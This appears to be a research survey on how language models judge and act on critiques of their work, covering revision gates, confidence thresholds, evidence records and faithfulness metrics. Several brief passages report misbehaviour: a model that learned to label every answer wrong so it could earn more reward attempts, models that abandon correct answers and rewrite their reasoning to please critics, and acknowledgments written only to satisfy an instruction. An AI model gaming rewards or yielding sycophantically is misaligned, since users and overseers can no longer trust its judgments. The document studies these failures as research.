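| Llama 3 8B | Two attempts | 33.3 | 35.4 | +2.1 |
| | SCoRe | 32.0 | 35.2 | +3.2 |
| | Verdict first | 35.1 | 36.7 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two attempts | 35.8 | 36.9 | +1.1 |
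| | SCoRe | 34.8 | 37.4 | +2.6 |
| | Verdict first | 36.3 | 38.3 | +2.0 |

Training to give a verdict produced the highest final scores with all three models, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. With two of the models, however, revision raised scores more under SCoRe. Much of the advantage of verdict training in those two cases was already present in the first answer, perhaps because learning to judge solutions also taught the models to write better ones.

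Training with explicit verdicts taught the models to judge answers. On MATH500, the 7B model trained this way recognised 76.4% of its wrong answers and 94.2% of its right ones. When trained with SCoRe instead, it recognised only 15.2% of its wrong answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because SCoRe training doesn't include verdicts, but it suggests that a model can learn to revise without learning to identify what is wrong.

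The verdicts were good, but the gains were small because the models often failed to fix the answers they had flagged. Out of 100 answers, the 1.5B model flagged about 25 of its 38 wrong ones and 5 or 6 of its 62 right ones, but after revision it had only 3 more right answers than before. It repaired somewhere between 12% and 34% of the wrong answers it flagged, depending on how many of the flagged right answers it broke.

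*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) removed the problem of judgment by telling five models whether their first answer was correct. In the formula, this gave the models perfect acceptance rates, so only the fix rate limited them. Compared with unaided self-reflection, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 for GPT-4o. A model with an outside reviewer should do better, since a good critique also says where the fault is.

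How the verdict is rewarded also matters. In one variant of *PAG*, the reward for later attempts also counted towards the judgment that triggered them. The model soon learned to call every answer wrong, because that gave it another attempt and another chance of a reward. *PAG*'s main method avoids this by rewarding each judgment only for its own accuracy.

A trained judgment doesn't have to be written. Zhang fitted small classifiers that use signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer to decide whether to revise. On yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% if it never revised, 72.3% if it always did, and 86.0% with the classifier. On questions about cause and effect, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 83.7% when it always revised, but only 56.1% with the classifier, the same as without revising. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, but they show why a test of verdicts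 should include both always revising and never revising as baselines. Comparing only with never revising would credit the verdict with improvements that always revising would also produce.

Moderately good judgment may add very little. Lee trained a classifier to estimate whether a model's first answer was right, and used it to decide when to steer the model towards keeping that answer. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier would rank the right one higher 81% of the time. Steering with the classifier raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when Lee used the answer key instead.

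### Tokens and labels

A written verdict costs tokens every time but can save the cost of a revision. Let v be the length of a verdict, r the length of a revision and s the share of critiques that lead to one. An author that always revises writes r tokens per critique, and one that gives a verdict first writes v + s × r on average. The verdict is therefore cheaper if

v < (1 − s) × r

In the illustration, the author that accepts 90% of valid and 10% of invalid critiques revises 26 answers out of 100, so the verdict saves tokens compared with revising every answer if it is less than 74% as long as a revision. This is easy when the revision is a whole code file but impossible for a multiple-choice question, where the revision is a single letter, and Qwen3-4B's replies in Lee's longer setting had a median length of 396 tokens. A verdict always adds tokens compared with silently ignoring bad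 critiques, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the author's decisions.

Several separate calls cost more still. Hou and colleagues estimate $2.00 per 1,000 questions for their four-call system, against $0.40 for step-by-step prompting.

Zhang gives a way to weigh such costs against the benefits. With the symbols λ for how bad a broken answer is compared with a missed repair, and η for the price of a token, the value of a policy is

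value = answers repaired − λ × answers broken − η × extra tokens

In the illustration, 9 answers are repaired and 5.6 are broken, so the gain disappears once λ reaches about 1.6, even if tokens carry no penalty. Zhang's own comparisons set λ to 1 and η to 0, so they measure only accuracy.

Training a model to give explicit verdicts may require human labeling as well as extra tokens. After automatic filtering, Pan and colleagues still had 48,027 code review comments, far too many for their experts to check, so they limited the work to ten repositories and reviewed 1,031 comments by hand. Training without a verdict, as Xu and colleagues did with ReCrit, requires only an answer key.

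The rebuttals from Kim and Khashabi could provide an easier way to label verdicts, at least for questions with known answers. When two models disagree, one supplies the answer and the other the critique, and the answer key shows whether to accept the critique. The label would apply only to the rebuttal's conclusion, though, so a rebuttal that reached the right answer through a false argument would still count as valid.

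## Making the revision depend on the verdict

An author model can label a critique invalid and still edit its work, because its earlier text influences what it writes next but doesn't determine it. Whether the verdict is binding therefore depends on the software around the model, which passes text between calls and controls whether an edit is kept. A *gate* is a rule in that software that allows or blocks a revision based on the verdict.

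### Advice, gates and thresholds

In the loosest arrangement, which has no gate, the program adds the verdict to the revision prompt, and the model may follow or disregard it. If the model that wrote the shop function wrongly dismissed the report of a crash, it could still notice the division by zero while rewriting the code. But it could also ignore a correct verdict, and nobody would know without comparing the verdict with the edit.

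With a hard gate, the program keeps the old version whenever the label is "invalid", without asking for a new one. Correct work can then break only if the author wrongly accepts an invalid critique, but every valid critique labelled "invalid" becomes a missed correction. A hard gate also preserves work that is wrong for a reason the reviewer didn't give, such as the proof about n² + n with the odd case still missing. If the whole review of the shop function gets one label, the program has to either block the repair of the crash or accept all three complaints.

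A per-point gate judges each complaint separately and passes on only the accepted ones:

```python
def respond(task, work, review):
    accepted = []
    for point in split(review):
        verdict = judge(task, work, point)    # evidence, reasons, label, action
        if verdict.label == "valid":
            accepted.append(verdict)
        elif verdict.label == "cannot tell":
            request_evidence(point)           # back to the reviewer
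    if not accepted:
        return work                           # no accepted fault, so no edit
    return revise(task, work, accepted)       # the review itself stays out
```

Here `judge` and `revise` are separate calls to the author model, and ordinary code does the rest. For the shop function, only the point about the crash reaches `revise`. That call receives the author's verdict, including its plan to return 0, but not the reviewer's suggestion to return None.

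This gate fails when points depend on each other. Suppose a reviewer asks the developer to store prices in cents and, in another comment, to divide them by 100 on the sales page. If only one comment is accepted, the page will show the wrong prices. The gate also controls only what goes into the revision, so the model can still rewrite parts of the work that nobody criticised, as GPT-5.2 did in *Seq@K*. Rerunning the tests, or listing changed lines that no accepted point explains, would catch some of these edits.

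A confidence threshold replaces the label with a number. The author estimates the probability *p* that the critique is valid, and the program allows a revision only if *p* is high enough. With the fix rate *f* and damage rate *d* from the net-gain formula, revising pays when *p* × *f* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *d*, so the threshold is

t = d / (f + d)

With the earlier illustration's rates, *f* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.7, the threshold is about 0.58. If needless edits broke the work only a tenth of the time, the threshold would fall to about 0.17, and the author should act even on some critiques that it thinks are probably wrong. This assumes that the author's probabilities track how likely each critique is to be right. An author that reports 0.9 for every critique would act on all of them.

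Some systems instead apply a threshold to the author's confidence in its own answer, and favour criticism when that confidence is low. This approach is weakest when the author is confident but wrong. Feedback already did little for such authors in Jiang and colleagues' tests, and a confidence threshold would prevent some of it from reaching them.

### Who judges the critique

Three published systems use judgments of critiques in different ways. All three prompt existing models without training them to judge critiques, so no reward depended on a correct verdict.

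*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system for competition proofs that comes closest to a per-point gate. A model drafts a proof and improves it once. The same model, prompted as a verifier, then writes a "bug report" that lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. An optional step reviews each item in the report and deletes any that isn't a real fault. The model revises the proof using the remaining items, and the loop starts again.

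The solver also reviews the remaining items itself. If it disagrees with one, its instructions encourage it to reword the proof to prevent the same misunderstanding. An invalid critique can therefore still lead to an edit. This is fairly safe in a proof, because a longer explanation rarely makes a sound step unsound. In code, the equivalent would be to add a comment or a test and leave the logic unchanged.

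False alarms matter a lot in this system because it accepts a proof only after the verifier passes it five times. Suppose the verifier wrongly objects to a sound proof 10% of the time and its runs are independent. The proof would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The same rule is very effective against bad proofs, since an error the verifier catches 70% of the time would slip through five runs about once in 400 attempts.

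The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model. When each model picked the best of 32 attempts, it scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. But Huang and Yang did not measure the system without the review of the bug report, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from that review. They informally judge that the verifier seldom misses critical errors, and that the critical errors it reports almost always call for some revision. In their impression, its false alarms tend to be about gaps that a mathematician wouldn't consider gaps. If so, the review mostly removes pedantic complaints, which are probably easier to recognise than a detailed but mistaken claim of error.

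In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) have a separate agent give the verdict. A main agent writes code, a reviewer comments on it, and a critic judges whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The code stays frozen while the reviewer and critic exchange text, and the main agent edits it only after they agree or run out of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role in their tests.

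This design leaves the code unchanged only if the reviewer finds no fault at first sight and the critic agrees at once. If the reviewer raises a false alarm, the critic refutes it and the reviewer withdraws it, the code still goes back to the main agent for editing, on the reasoning that code which needed a debate isn't good enough yet. So a verdict of "invalid" can't by itself protect correct code from revision.

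On 105 programming problems, a single reviewer followed by one edit solved 77%, no better than writing the code without a review. Adding the critic raised this to 87%, although that version could also review and edit more than once. On 500 real software issues, the full protocol solved 75.2%, against 71.6% for the agent alone, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In this second test, the protocol was only a text document given to the agent, so nothing enforced its rules, including the one against early edits.

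At first, the critic agreed too easily. Qiu and Gill also scored the reviews on 100 real code changes using F1, which combines the share of a review's comments that match those of human reviewers with the share of human comments the review found. The pair of agents scored 0.457, while a single reviewer scored 0.495. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in.

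To address this, the researchers changed the prompt so that the critic could agree with a complaint, disagree by citing code that contradicts it, or express doubt without such evidence. If the critic expressed doubt, the reviewer had to cite code that either confirmed or refuted the bug. The score rose to 0.533. Since the researchers designed the new prompt after studying failures on this benchmark, the gain might be smaller on new code.

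Even a real verdict can overlook whether a complaint is within the scope of the task. In one of the software issues, the task was to add a single option to a function that writes tables. The reviewer wondered what would happen if a user called the matching read function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the task. The main agent then added a new read function, removed an existing setting, and failed the tests. Without review, the same agent had passed them with a shorter change. The critic's instructions covered real bugs and missed bugs but had no label for complaints outside the task.

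In the third system, the agent that wrote the answer judges the critiques itself, but too late for its judgement to gate the revision. In *PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), five agents answer a question and criticise each other over five rounds, and each agent receives two critiques per round. The agent must mark each critique ACCEPT or REJECT and give a one-sentence reason. It does this in the same response as its new answer, and the required format puts the answer first. The agent has therefore already decided whether to change its answer before it labels the critiques, so the labels aren't verdicts in the strict sense.

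The program doesn't check the decisions against the answer either. It uses them to calculate each critic's influence, and tends to give the most influential critics a smaller audience in the next round so that no agent dominates. It also favours pairing a critic whose confidence is at least 4, on a scale of 1 to 5, with an author whose confidence is at most 3 and whose answer differs. An author that is wrong with a confidence of 5 still receives two critiques, but the program doesn't favour critics who disagree with that author.

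Authors accepted 60.6% of critiques under this scheme. They corrected 33.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 9.6% of their right ones. Feng and colleagues also tested debates with fixed or random pairings, in which authors accepted 55.6% to 59.7% of critiques and abandoned 11.1% to 12.7% of right answers. Authors also stated accept or reject decisions in those debates, so the improvement came from the choice of critics and provides little evidence about the value of stating a decision. The acceptance rates also don't show how many accepted critiques were valid.

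### When a correct warning changes nothing

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the link between critique and revision matters. They ran two designs on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, with the open model gpt-oss-120b in every role. Neither design asks the author model for a verdict on the critique, so the comparison is between two ways of delivering a critique.

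The first design is a pipeline in which a planner breaks down the problem, an executor writes an answer and a reviewer comments on it. The comment appears in the executor's prompt, in a separate field labelled as advice. After two rounds, the pipeline submits an answer. In the second design, three peers discuss a shared answer, and each can approve it, reject it or propose a correction. The group submits an answer only when all three approve. Both designs get up to three submissions per problem, with a hint after each failure.

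| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that concerned a wrong answer (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that drew a warning (recall) | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Answer changed after a correct warning (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Answer repaired after a correct warning | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answer kept after a false alarm | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

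The pipeline's reviewer had higher precision (0.861 against 0.644), but the executor usually kept the same answer after a correct warning. A warning counts as correct here if the answer was wrong, even if the reviewer named a fault that didn't exist. Some of the ignored warnings may therefore have been invalid critiques of wrong answers, like the charge of circularity against the incomplete proof.

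One problem was to find the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence from growing without limit. The executor answered 1. The reviewer found a mistake in the argument, and in the next and last round it pointed out that some values above 1 also work and proposed √(1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹). The pipeline still submitted 1. The right answer was 1 + 2⁻²⁰²⁰, very slightly larger than the reviewer's value. Adopting the reviewer's value would have counted as uptake, but the answer would still have been wrong.

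Uptake explains only part of the gap in repairs. When the pipeline changed a wrong answer after a warning, the new answer was right 15.1% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the group. If the pipeline had changed these wrong answers as often as the group did, with the same 15.1% success rate, it would have fixed about 14% of them (0.935 × 0.151), half the group's share.

Uptake explains even less of the gap in final accuracy. Counting both repairs and breakages, the rounds of review within each attempt raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the group discussion. Much of the group's lead probably came from better drafts before review began. The group also used about 50% more tokens than the pipeline.

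### Why an acknowledgment is not a verdict

Yang and colleagues tried to stop the executor from ignoring its reviewer by requiring it to write a sentence of the form "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted ..." before giving its revised answer. Uptake fell from 0.336 to 0.175 (an appendix table gives 0.200), and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The share of wrong drafts that still had the same wrong answer at the end of the attempt rose from 48.8% to 79.2%.

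The researchers suggest that the model could follow the new instruction just by writing the acknowledgment, whatever it did with the answer. That explains why uptake didn't rise, though it's less clear why uptake fell by almost half. They tested only one wording and caution that other forms of acknowledgment might work better.

Unlike a verdict, an acknowledgment makes no claim about the work. "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted a crash on empty lists" is true whether or not the function crashes, and it is compatible with any edit or none, so a program can check only that the sentence is there. "Valid: an empty list raises a division error, so the function should return 0" can be false, and anyone can test it by running the function. It also conflicts with an unchanged file, and a program can detect that conflict and hold back the submission. A training method can reward the verdict's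 label and reasons.

A prompted verdict could also become a formality if no gate makes the revision depend on it. The experiment didn't include a prompted verdict, so it can't show whether asking "Is this valid, and why?" would have raised uptake.

In another variant, the executor saw the reviewer's comment next to its current answer, in the main part of its prompt. Final accuracy rose to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline's. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that presenting critiques more directly helps author models follow them. However, uptake was only about 0.23 to 0.25, higher than with the required acknowledgment but lower than the original pipeline's 0.336, so something other than uptake must have produced the higher accuracy. The researchers think the change may have improved earlier steps, leaving fewer problems to correct.

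### Acting on good critiques and resisting bad ones

The pipeline's weakness helped it after false alarms, when it kept its correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 71% for the group.

Neither design distinguished well between correct warnings and false alarms. The pipeline changed its answer after 33.6% of correct warnings and 19.9% of false alarms, a ratio of 1.7. For the group, the figures were 93.5% and 64.8%, a ratio of 1.4. Some of the changes after false alarms only replaced one form of a correct answer with another, or were reversed later. The designs differed mainly in how readily the author revised after any warning.

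Which design is better then depends on how often the reviewer is right. The repair and breakage rates give the net number of answers gained per 100 warnings:

| Warnings that are correct | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 86.1% (the pipeline's reviewer) | +3.3 | +20.6 |
| 64.4% (the group's reviewers) | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| 40% | −2.7 | −6.1 |

Each design ran with its own reviewers, so the actual comparison is +3.3 against +8.0. The other figures assume that the rates would stay the same with different reviewers. On that assumption, the group's readiness to revise is an advantage when more than about 48% of warnings are correct. Below that point, the pipeline loses less. Combining the pipeline's precise reviewer with the group's high uptake would give the best result.

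Adding more rounds of review to the pipeline brought the same trade-off. Final accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.3%, but the share of false alarms that turned a correct answer into a wrong one rose from about 8% to 18%.

A verdict-based gate could escape this trade-off only if its verdicts separated valid critiques from invalid ones better than the verdicts here did. With poor verdicts, a strict gate would behave like the pipeline and a lenient one like the group.

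Higher uptake doesn't guarantee a better result with a weaker model either. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 835 of the problems with Gemma 3 27B, which is smaller and weaker. The group again had higher uptake than the pipeline, 74.2% against 9.2%, and repaired more wrong answers after a warning, 17.4% against 0.9%. Yet the pipeline finished with higher accuracy, 65.6% against the group's 58.7%. It was already ahead on the first submission, by 43.4% to 38.3%.

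## Recording evidence before reading the critique

A gate enforces whatever verdict the author gives, even if the critique has already swayed that verdict. Kim and Khashabi found signs of this in their conversation logs. Models that gave in to a rebuttal distorted or discarded their original reasoning to match it, and rarely apologised. Putting the reasons before the label can't prevent this, because the author writes both after reading the critique.

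Bui measured how a complaint changes an author's confidence. Gemini models rated how confident they were that finished code changes met each requirement, then did so again after a complaint that named no fault. Across 10,323 ratings, confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement. In the strongest models, it fell more when the code met the requirement.

By Bayes' rule, confidence after a complaint should depend on two things:

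log-odds after = log-odds before + log [P(complaint | work right) / P(complaint | work wrong)]

Suppose an author is 95% sure its code works, or 19 to 1. If users send vague complaints twice as often about broken code as about working code, a vague complaint should lower the odds to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. To bring the author down to 50%, such complaints would have to be 19 times as common for broken code. An author that reads the complaint first can set its starting odds too low by discounting its earlier checks, or a tendency to agree can make it overestimate how much more common such complaints are for broken code. Bui's method, Thinking-in-Bets, has the author write down its starting odds before the complaint arrives. The name comes from a book by Annie Duke, who advises people to record their beliefs before they learn how a decision turned out.

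### The record and the rule

Thinking-in-Bets requires no training. Before the program reveals the user's next message, the author model writes a private list of three to ten claims about the current work in a separate call. Each claim comes with a probability *p* of being correct and the evidence for it, such as a passing test or "none (guess)". The record also lists rejected approaches so the author doesn't go back to them. The program then delivers the user's message with the record and a set of rules attached.

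The author works out which claims the complaint concerns and leaves the others alone. What it does next depends on its earlier confidence and on how specific the complaint is:

| | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim (*p* at least 0.5) | Keep the work and ask which case failed | Check the reported fault and revise only if the check confirms it |
| Weak claim (*p* below 0.5) | Ask one question before editing if several claims could be at fault | Fix that part and leave the rest |

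After any check, the author updates *p* and applies the same threshold again. For the shop function, the author might have recorded 0.95 for ordinary sales days, which it had tested, and 0.4 for days without sales, which it hadn't. If it then read a report that an empty list crashes the function, it would fix only that case.

Bui chose the 0.5 threshold by hand. It matches the earlier formula, d / (f + d), only if the fix rate equals the damage rate.

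The author writes the record before there is a critique to judge, so the record isn't a verdict on a critique. The author judges the critique later and never has to state whether it is valid. Bui's results are therefore evidence about when to record a judgment of the work, and they don't measure the effect of explicit verdicts.

The method has three schedules. In *Always-On*, the model writes a record before every user message. In *On-Demand*, it first gives a quick estimate of its overall confidence and writes the full record only if that estimate is below 0.9. In *Draft-First*, which is for tasks without a user, the model lists the claims its finished draft depends on and rechecks the weakest before submitting. Draft-First raised accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 1 to 5 points, but that test didn't involve a critique.

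### A vague complaint about working code

In one of Bui's sessions, a simulated user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to extend httpx, a Python library for web requests, so that it kept a site's cookies during login. By the fourth message the code was finished and its tests passed. The user then wrote that the cookie handling "doesn't seem right" and told the model to "redo it."

Without a record, the agent apologised and moved the cookie handling to another part of the code. All 153 hidden tests had passed before this change, but three now failed. With Always-On, the agent had already recorded with 0.95 confidence that the code updates the cookies before it sends the final request, and had cited a passing test. The complaint didn't include a failing case, so the agent left the file unchanged, explained how the login worked and asked which case needed changing. All 153 tests still passed.

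A record can also be wrong. In another session, the agent kept its working code after a vague complaint, but wrote in its next record that the code needed revision and cited the complaint as evidence. When the user complained again, the agent rewrote the module, and the new version no longer met five of the six goals the old one had met.

### Before the complaint or after it

The clearest test of timing used reports and calculations from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. Five Gemini models each received 15 correct drafts with a mistaken complaint and 5 flawed drafts with a valid one. In one condition, the model wrote its record before reading the complaint, and in another, it wrote the same kind of record under the same rules after reading it.

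| | False reversals | Flawed drafts fixed | Drafts correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 58% |
| Record written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 65% |
| Record written before the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 89% |

Recording evidence before reading the critique gained 31 points, while recording it afterwards gained only 7. Bui's explanation is that an author that has read the objection rationalises it and writes a weaker record. Recording did not help the strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, which made no false reversals without a record and one with it. Its share of correct drafts fell from 95% to 90%.

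The effect looks even larger on code changes from two benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-Interact. After a vague complaint, the five models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments without a record (744 of 6,074) and 0.02% with one (1 of 6,130). But the models only rated fixed code, and a model that ignored every critique would also make few false reversals. Bui also tried a stricter version in which the author had to keep every claim it had rated at 0.75 or higher. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.56–0.77 to about 0.50 in all four models tested, which is the score of an author that never revises.

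When the models answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam and then faced criticism, false reversals fell from 37.1% to 12.3% and overall accuracy rose from 48.9% to 54.9%. The strongest model's accuracy again fell, from 68.1% to 63.8%.

### Compared with an instruction to stand firm

Telling the model to stand firm unless the user gives new evidence takes much less work than having it record evidence first, and it works surprisingly well against mistaken complaints. In a separate run of the code ratings with four smaller Gemini models, the instruction alone reduced average false reversals from 15.9% to 4.4% on SWE-Together and from 11.4% to 1.9% on SWE-Interact. The full method reduced them to 1.0% and 0.7%, respectively.

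Bui also reran the report test at low reasoning effort. Averaged over the five models, 64% of drafts were correct after review with no intervention, 92% with the instruction and 94% with the full method. The most insistent of four prompts telling the model not to change its answer reached 97%, but three quarters of the complaints were mistaken, which favours keeping the original answer. The before-and-after comparison shows that timing matters if the author writes a record, but on this task writing one was hardly better than one line of instruction.

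A fairer test used 476 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half with a misleading hint and half with a valid one. As the prompts became more insistent, models resisted more of the misleading hints but also rejected more of the valid ones. Thinking-in-Bets had the highest balanced accuracy, or tied for it, in all four models, scoring 63% to 79%. This was up to 2.4 points above the most insistent prompt and 0.2 to 3.0 points above the simple instruction.

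The advantage was clearer in a small test where valid bug reports arrived while the agent was still coding. When told to stand firm, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the code unedited after 6 of 11 valid reports. When it had a record of the evidence, it edited the code after all 11. With neither the instruction nor the record, it also edited after every valid report (14 of 14). It completed 6 of 17 tasks both with and without the record.

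On SycEval, a set of questions with open-ended answers, false reversals fell in all five models, but balanced accuracy fell in four of them. The record made Gemini 3.5 Flash less likely to change its answer, whether right or wrong, and the figures imply that its successful corrections dropped from about 64% to 46%.

Most of the review tests used low reasoning effort, whereas Lee recommends allowing full replies when testing for sycophancy. At higher effort, the models without a record might have been better at distinguishing good complaints from bad ones, so the record might have helped less.

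### Commitment to unfinished work

Needless edits also became less common when agents wrote code over several turns. On SWE-Interact, four models edited files after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints when they had no record, and after 23% to 50% when they had one. The rate for the smallest model, 3.5 Flash-Lite, rose from 53.6% to 59.1%.

Fewer needless edits didn't reliably mean more finished tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 14 of 20 tasks instead of 11, and 4.0 Argon completed 14 of 40 instead of 12, but the other three models completed fewer. 3.6 Flash's completion rate fell from 45% to 25%.

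The results were worse when mistaken complaints and valid bug reports both arrived during coding. These are the totals for four smaller models, with 80 sessions per method:

| When the agent wrote a record | False reversals | Successful corrections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.8% | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| After each message | 11.5% | 46.9% | 33.8% |
| Before each message (Always-On) | 12.1% | 39.1% | 27.5% |
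| Before a message, if unsure (On-Demand) | 11.1% | 46.2% | 36.2% |

Agents without a record did best on corrections and completed tasks, and those that always recorded first did worst. Bui attributes this to early commitment, where an agent that records claims about a half-written program before running its tests may later defend guesses as though it had checked them. On-Demand reduced the problem and used 85% fewer tokens for records than Always-On. With 3.8 Flash, the best case, it raised successful corrections from 12 of 23 to 17 of 23, though slightly fewer tasks passed (52.5% against 57.5%).

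The same weakness appeared in a financial analysis test. The smaller models' first calculations were often wrong, and more than 70% of the replies contained a helpful correction. Recording first cut the share of correct answers from 66–74% to 20–52% in the four smaller models, and from 86% to 84% in 4.0 Argon. In another run, writing the record after the reply changed the results by no more than 8 points. When the first judgment is bad, an author may be better off letting the critique influence it.

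Records made more sense once the agent had finished and tested its code. In one experiment, a reviewer challenged a single requirement of a submitted patch, and a hidden test determined whether the complaint was valid. The four smaller models broke 9% to 21% of the correctly met requirements without a record and 0% to 9% with a record of claims and probabilities. Three of the four also ended with more passing patches when they kept a record, but for two of those three, the patches were already better before the complaint arrived. The record also made 3.8 Flash miss more real bugs. It left the code unedited after 10 of 25 valid reports with a record, compared with 4 of 24 without one.

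All these tests used Gemini models and mostly brief complaints from simulated users. Of the 85 main comparisons, 25 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, including the gains in the code ratings and the report test.

### Asking a copy that lacks the biasing information

Another way to get an uninfluenced judgment is to ask a fresh copy of the model that never sees the influence. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up. The model read both people's accounts and had to pick a side. The prompts varied only in which account they labelled as the user's and which came first.

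GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B both strongly favoured the user's position. For GPT-4.1, labelling a position as the user's raised the log-odds of choosing it by 9.34 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than 10,000. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore who the user was, or to imagine it didn't know, reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic turned the bias against the user. Qwen2.5-7B remained heavily biased under every instruction.

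Christian and Mazor then gave each model the answer of a fresh copy of itself that had read about "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of "me" and "them". This reduced the bias far more than any instruction did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Models that could choose whether to consult a copy rarely did so in these disputes, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

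A related experiment on loans, promotions and similar decisions shows why the copy has to be separate. GPT-4.1 was given each case in the same conversation as a rewritten version that left out race and gender. When it was asked to consider only the rewritten version, its answers were further from those of a copy that never saw race or gender than when it was given no instruction. By analogy, asking an author to forget a critique it has just read probably won't restore its earlier judgment.

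The blinded copy sees both sides' arguments and lacks only the user's identity, whereas in Thinking-in-Bets, the author records its claims before seeing any of the critique. That keeps the record independent of the critique, but the record can't be used to check whether a fault the author never considered is real.

### What a trained author should see

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have trained an author model to judge critiques using evidence it recorded before reading them. What follows is inference from these experiments and related training methods.

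The author has to read the critique's claim and its witness (the evidence a checker can verify), but it may not need the reviewer's wording. In Kim and Khashabi's study, models accepted an alternative answer 24.1% of the time when a formal message asked them to assess it, and 84.5% when the user wrote "The answer should be C". Neither message gave reasons. A program could therefore restate each complaint in neutral terms and remove signs of who sent it before asking the author for a verdict. It should keep the reviewer's track record, if there is one, because a complaint from a reviewer that is usually right is more likely to be correct.

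A judgment made without the critique looks like a convenient training target because the model can produce it without human labels. Consistency training already uses this idea. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue, which made the model less sycophantic. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), a teacher model that sees only the question guides a student that also sees a user's wrong suggestion.

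This target would probably teach the author to ignore critiques. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four such methods, using hints like "I believe the answer is B". Right hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, because a model can satisfy all these objectives by ignoring the hint. Correcting the targets with an answer key mostly weakened the whole effect. The hints contained no evidence, so a critique with a failing test might keep more of its influence, but the incentive to ignore it would be the same.

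The record therefore seems more useful as an input than as the right answer. A training example could contain the task, the work, the earlier record and the critique, and an independent test or expert could supply the verdict label. The examples would need to include both right and wrong confident records. If the records were nearly always right, the author could learn to reject any critique that contradicted one, as the smaller models seemed to do in the financial test.

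Even without such training, a model may give its own earlier answer too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues never saw Gemma 3 12B change its answer when the prompt showed it its first answer and no advice. Including some examples without a record, or with only the record's evidence, might keep the author from trusting the judgment because it was its own.

A program could also fill in the evidence from test logs, which would keep an earlier complaint from being recorded as fact. When Bui's models had no tools, asking them for evidence often produced filler such as "checked manually" and slightly lowered accuracy. Each probability should cover a single requirement, because the models judged single requirements much more accurately than whole patches.

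A reward could then measure how far the critique moves the author from its recorded confidence. *BASIL* (2025) describes fine-tuning that rewards models for updating their beliefs according to Bayes' rule, and reports less sycophancy and smaller errors. With real critiques, though, someone would first have to estimate how much evidence each one provides. An outside label for the verdict avoids that step.

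The record could also describe the task instead of the draft. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models write down what success would look like before judging an agent's actions on a website or computer. If the request was to buy the cheapest opaque phone case, a model might note that the agent should sort the cases by price. This improved the detection of failures by up to 25 percentage points. An author could list what its code must do before reading a critique. This wouldn't commit the author to an unfinished draft, because it wouldn't be claiming that the draft is right.

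## Whether the verdict determines the final decision

A verdict on a critique is *faithful* if it follows from the model's stated reasons and determines the model's final decision. Both conditions need to be checked, because a model can write a careful verdict and then not act on it, or act on its verdict after giving reasons that had nothing to do with its choice.

Suppose the model responds to the mistaken bug report about the page loader with "Invalid. The server sets hasNext to false on the last page" but adds a page counter anyway. Its action contradicts its label. If it gives the same reason but labels the report valid and adds the counter, its action matches its label, but the label contradicts the reason. A program that only compares labels with edits would not detect this second contradiction.

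### Counting mismatches

A label and an action can disagree in two ways, and each needs its own rate:

rejected but changed = (rejected critiques whose requested change the author makes) / (all rejected critiques)

accepted but unchanged = (accepted critiques whose fault the author doesn't try to fix) / (all accepted critiques)

Pooling the rejected-but-changed and accepted-but-unchanged cases into one rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose an author receives 100 critiques, accepts 95 and edits its work after all 100. Only 5% of its labels conflict with its actions, but its rejected-but-changed rate is 100%, because it edited after all five critiques it rejected. When the two rates are calculated separately, they add up to zero if an author's edits always match its labels and 100% if its edits are unrelated to them. For example, an author that edits 60% of the time regardless of its label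 will have a rejected-but-changed rate of 60% and an accepted-but-unchanged rate of 40%.

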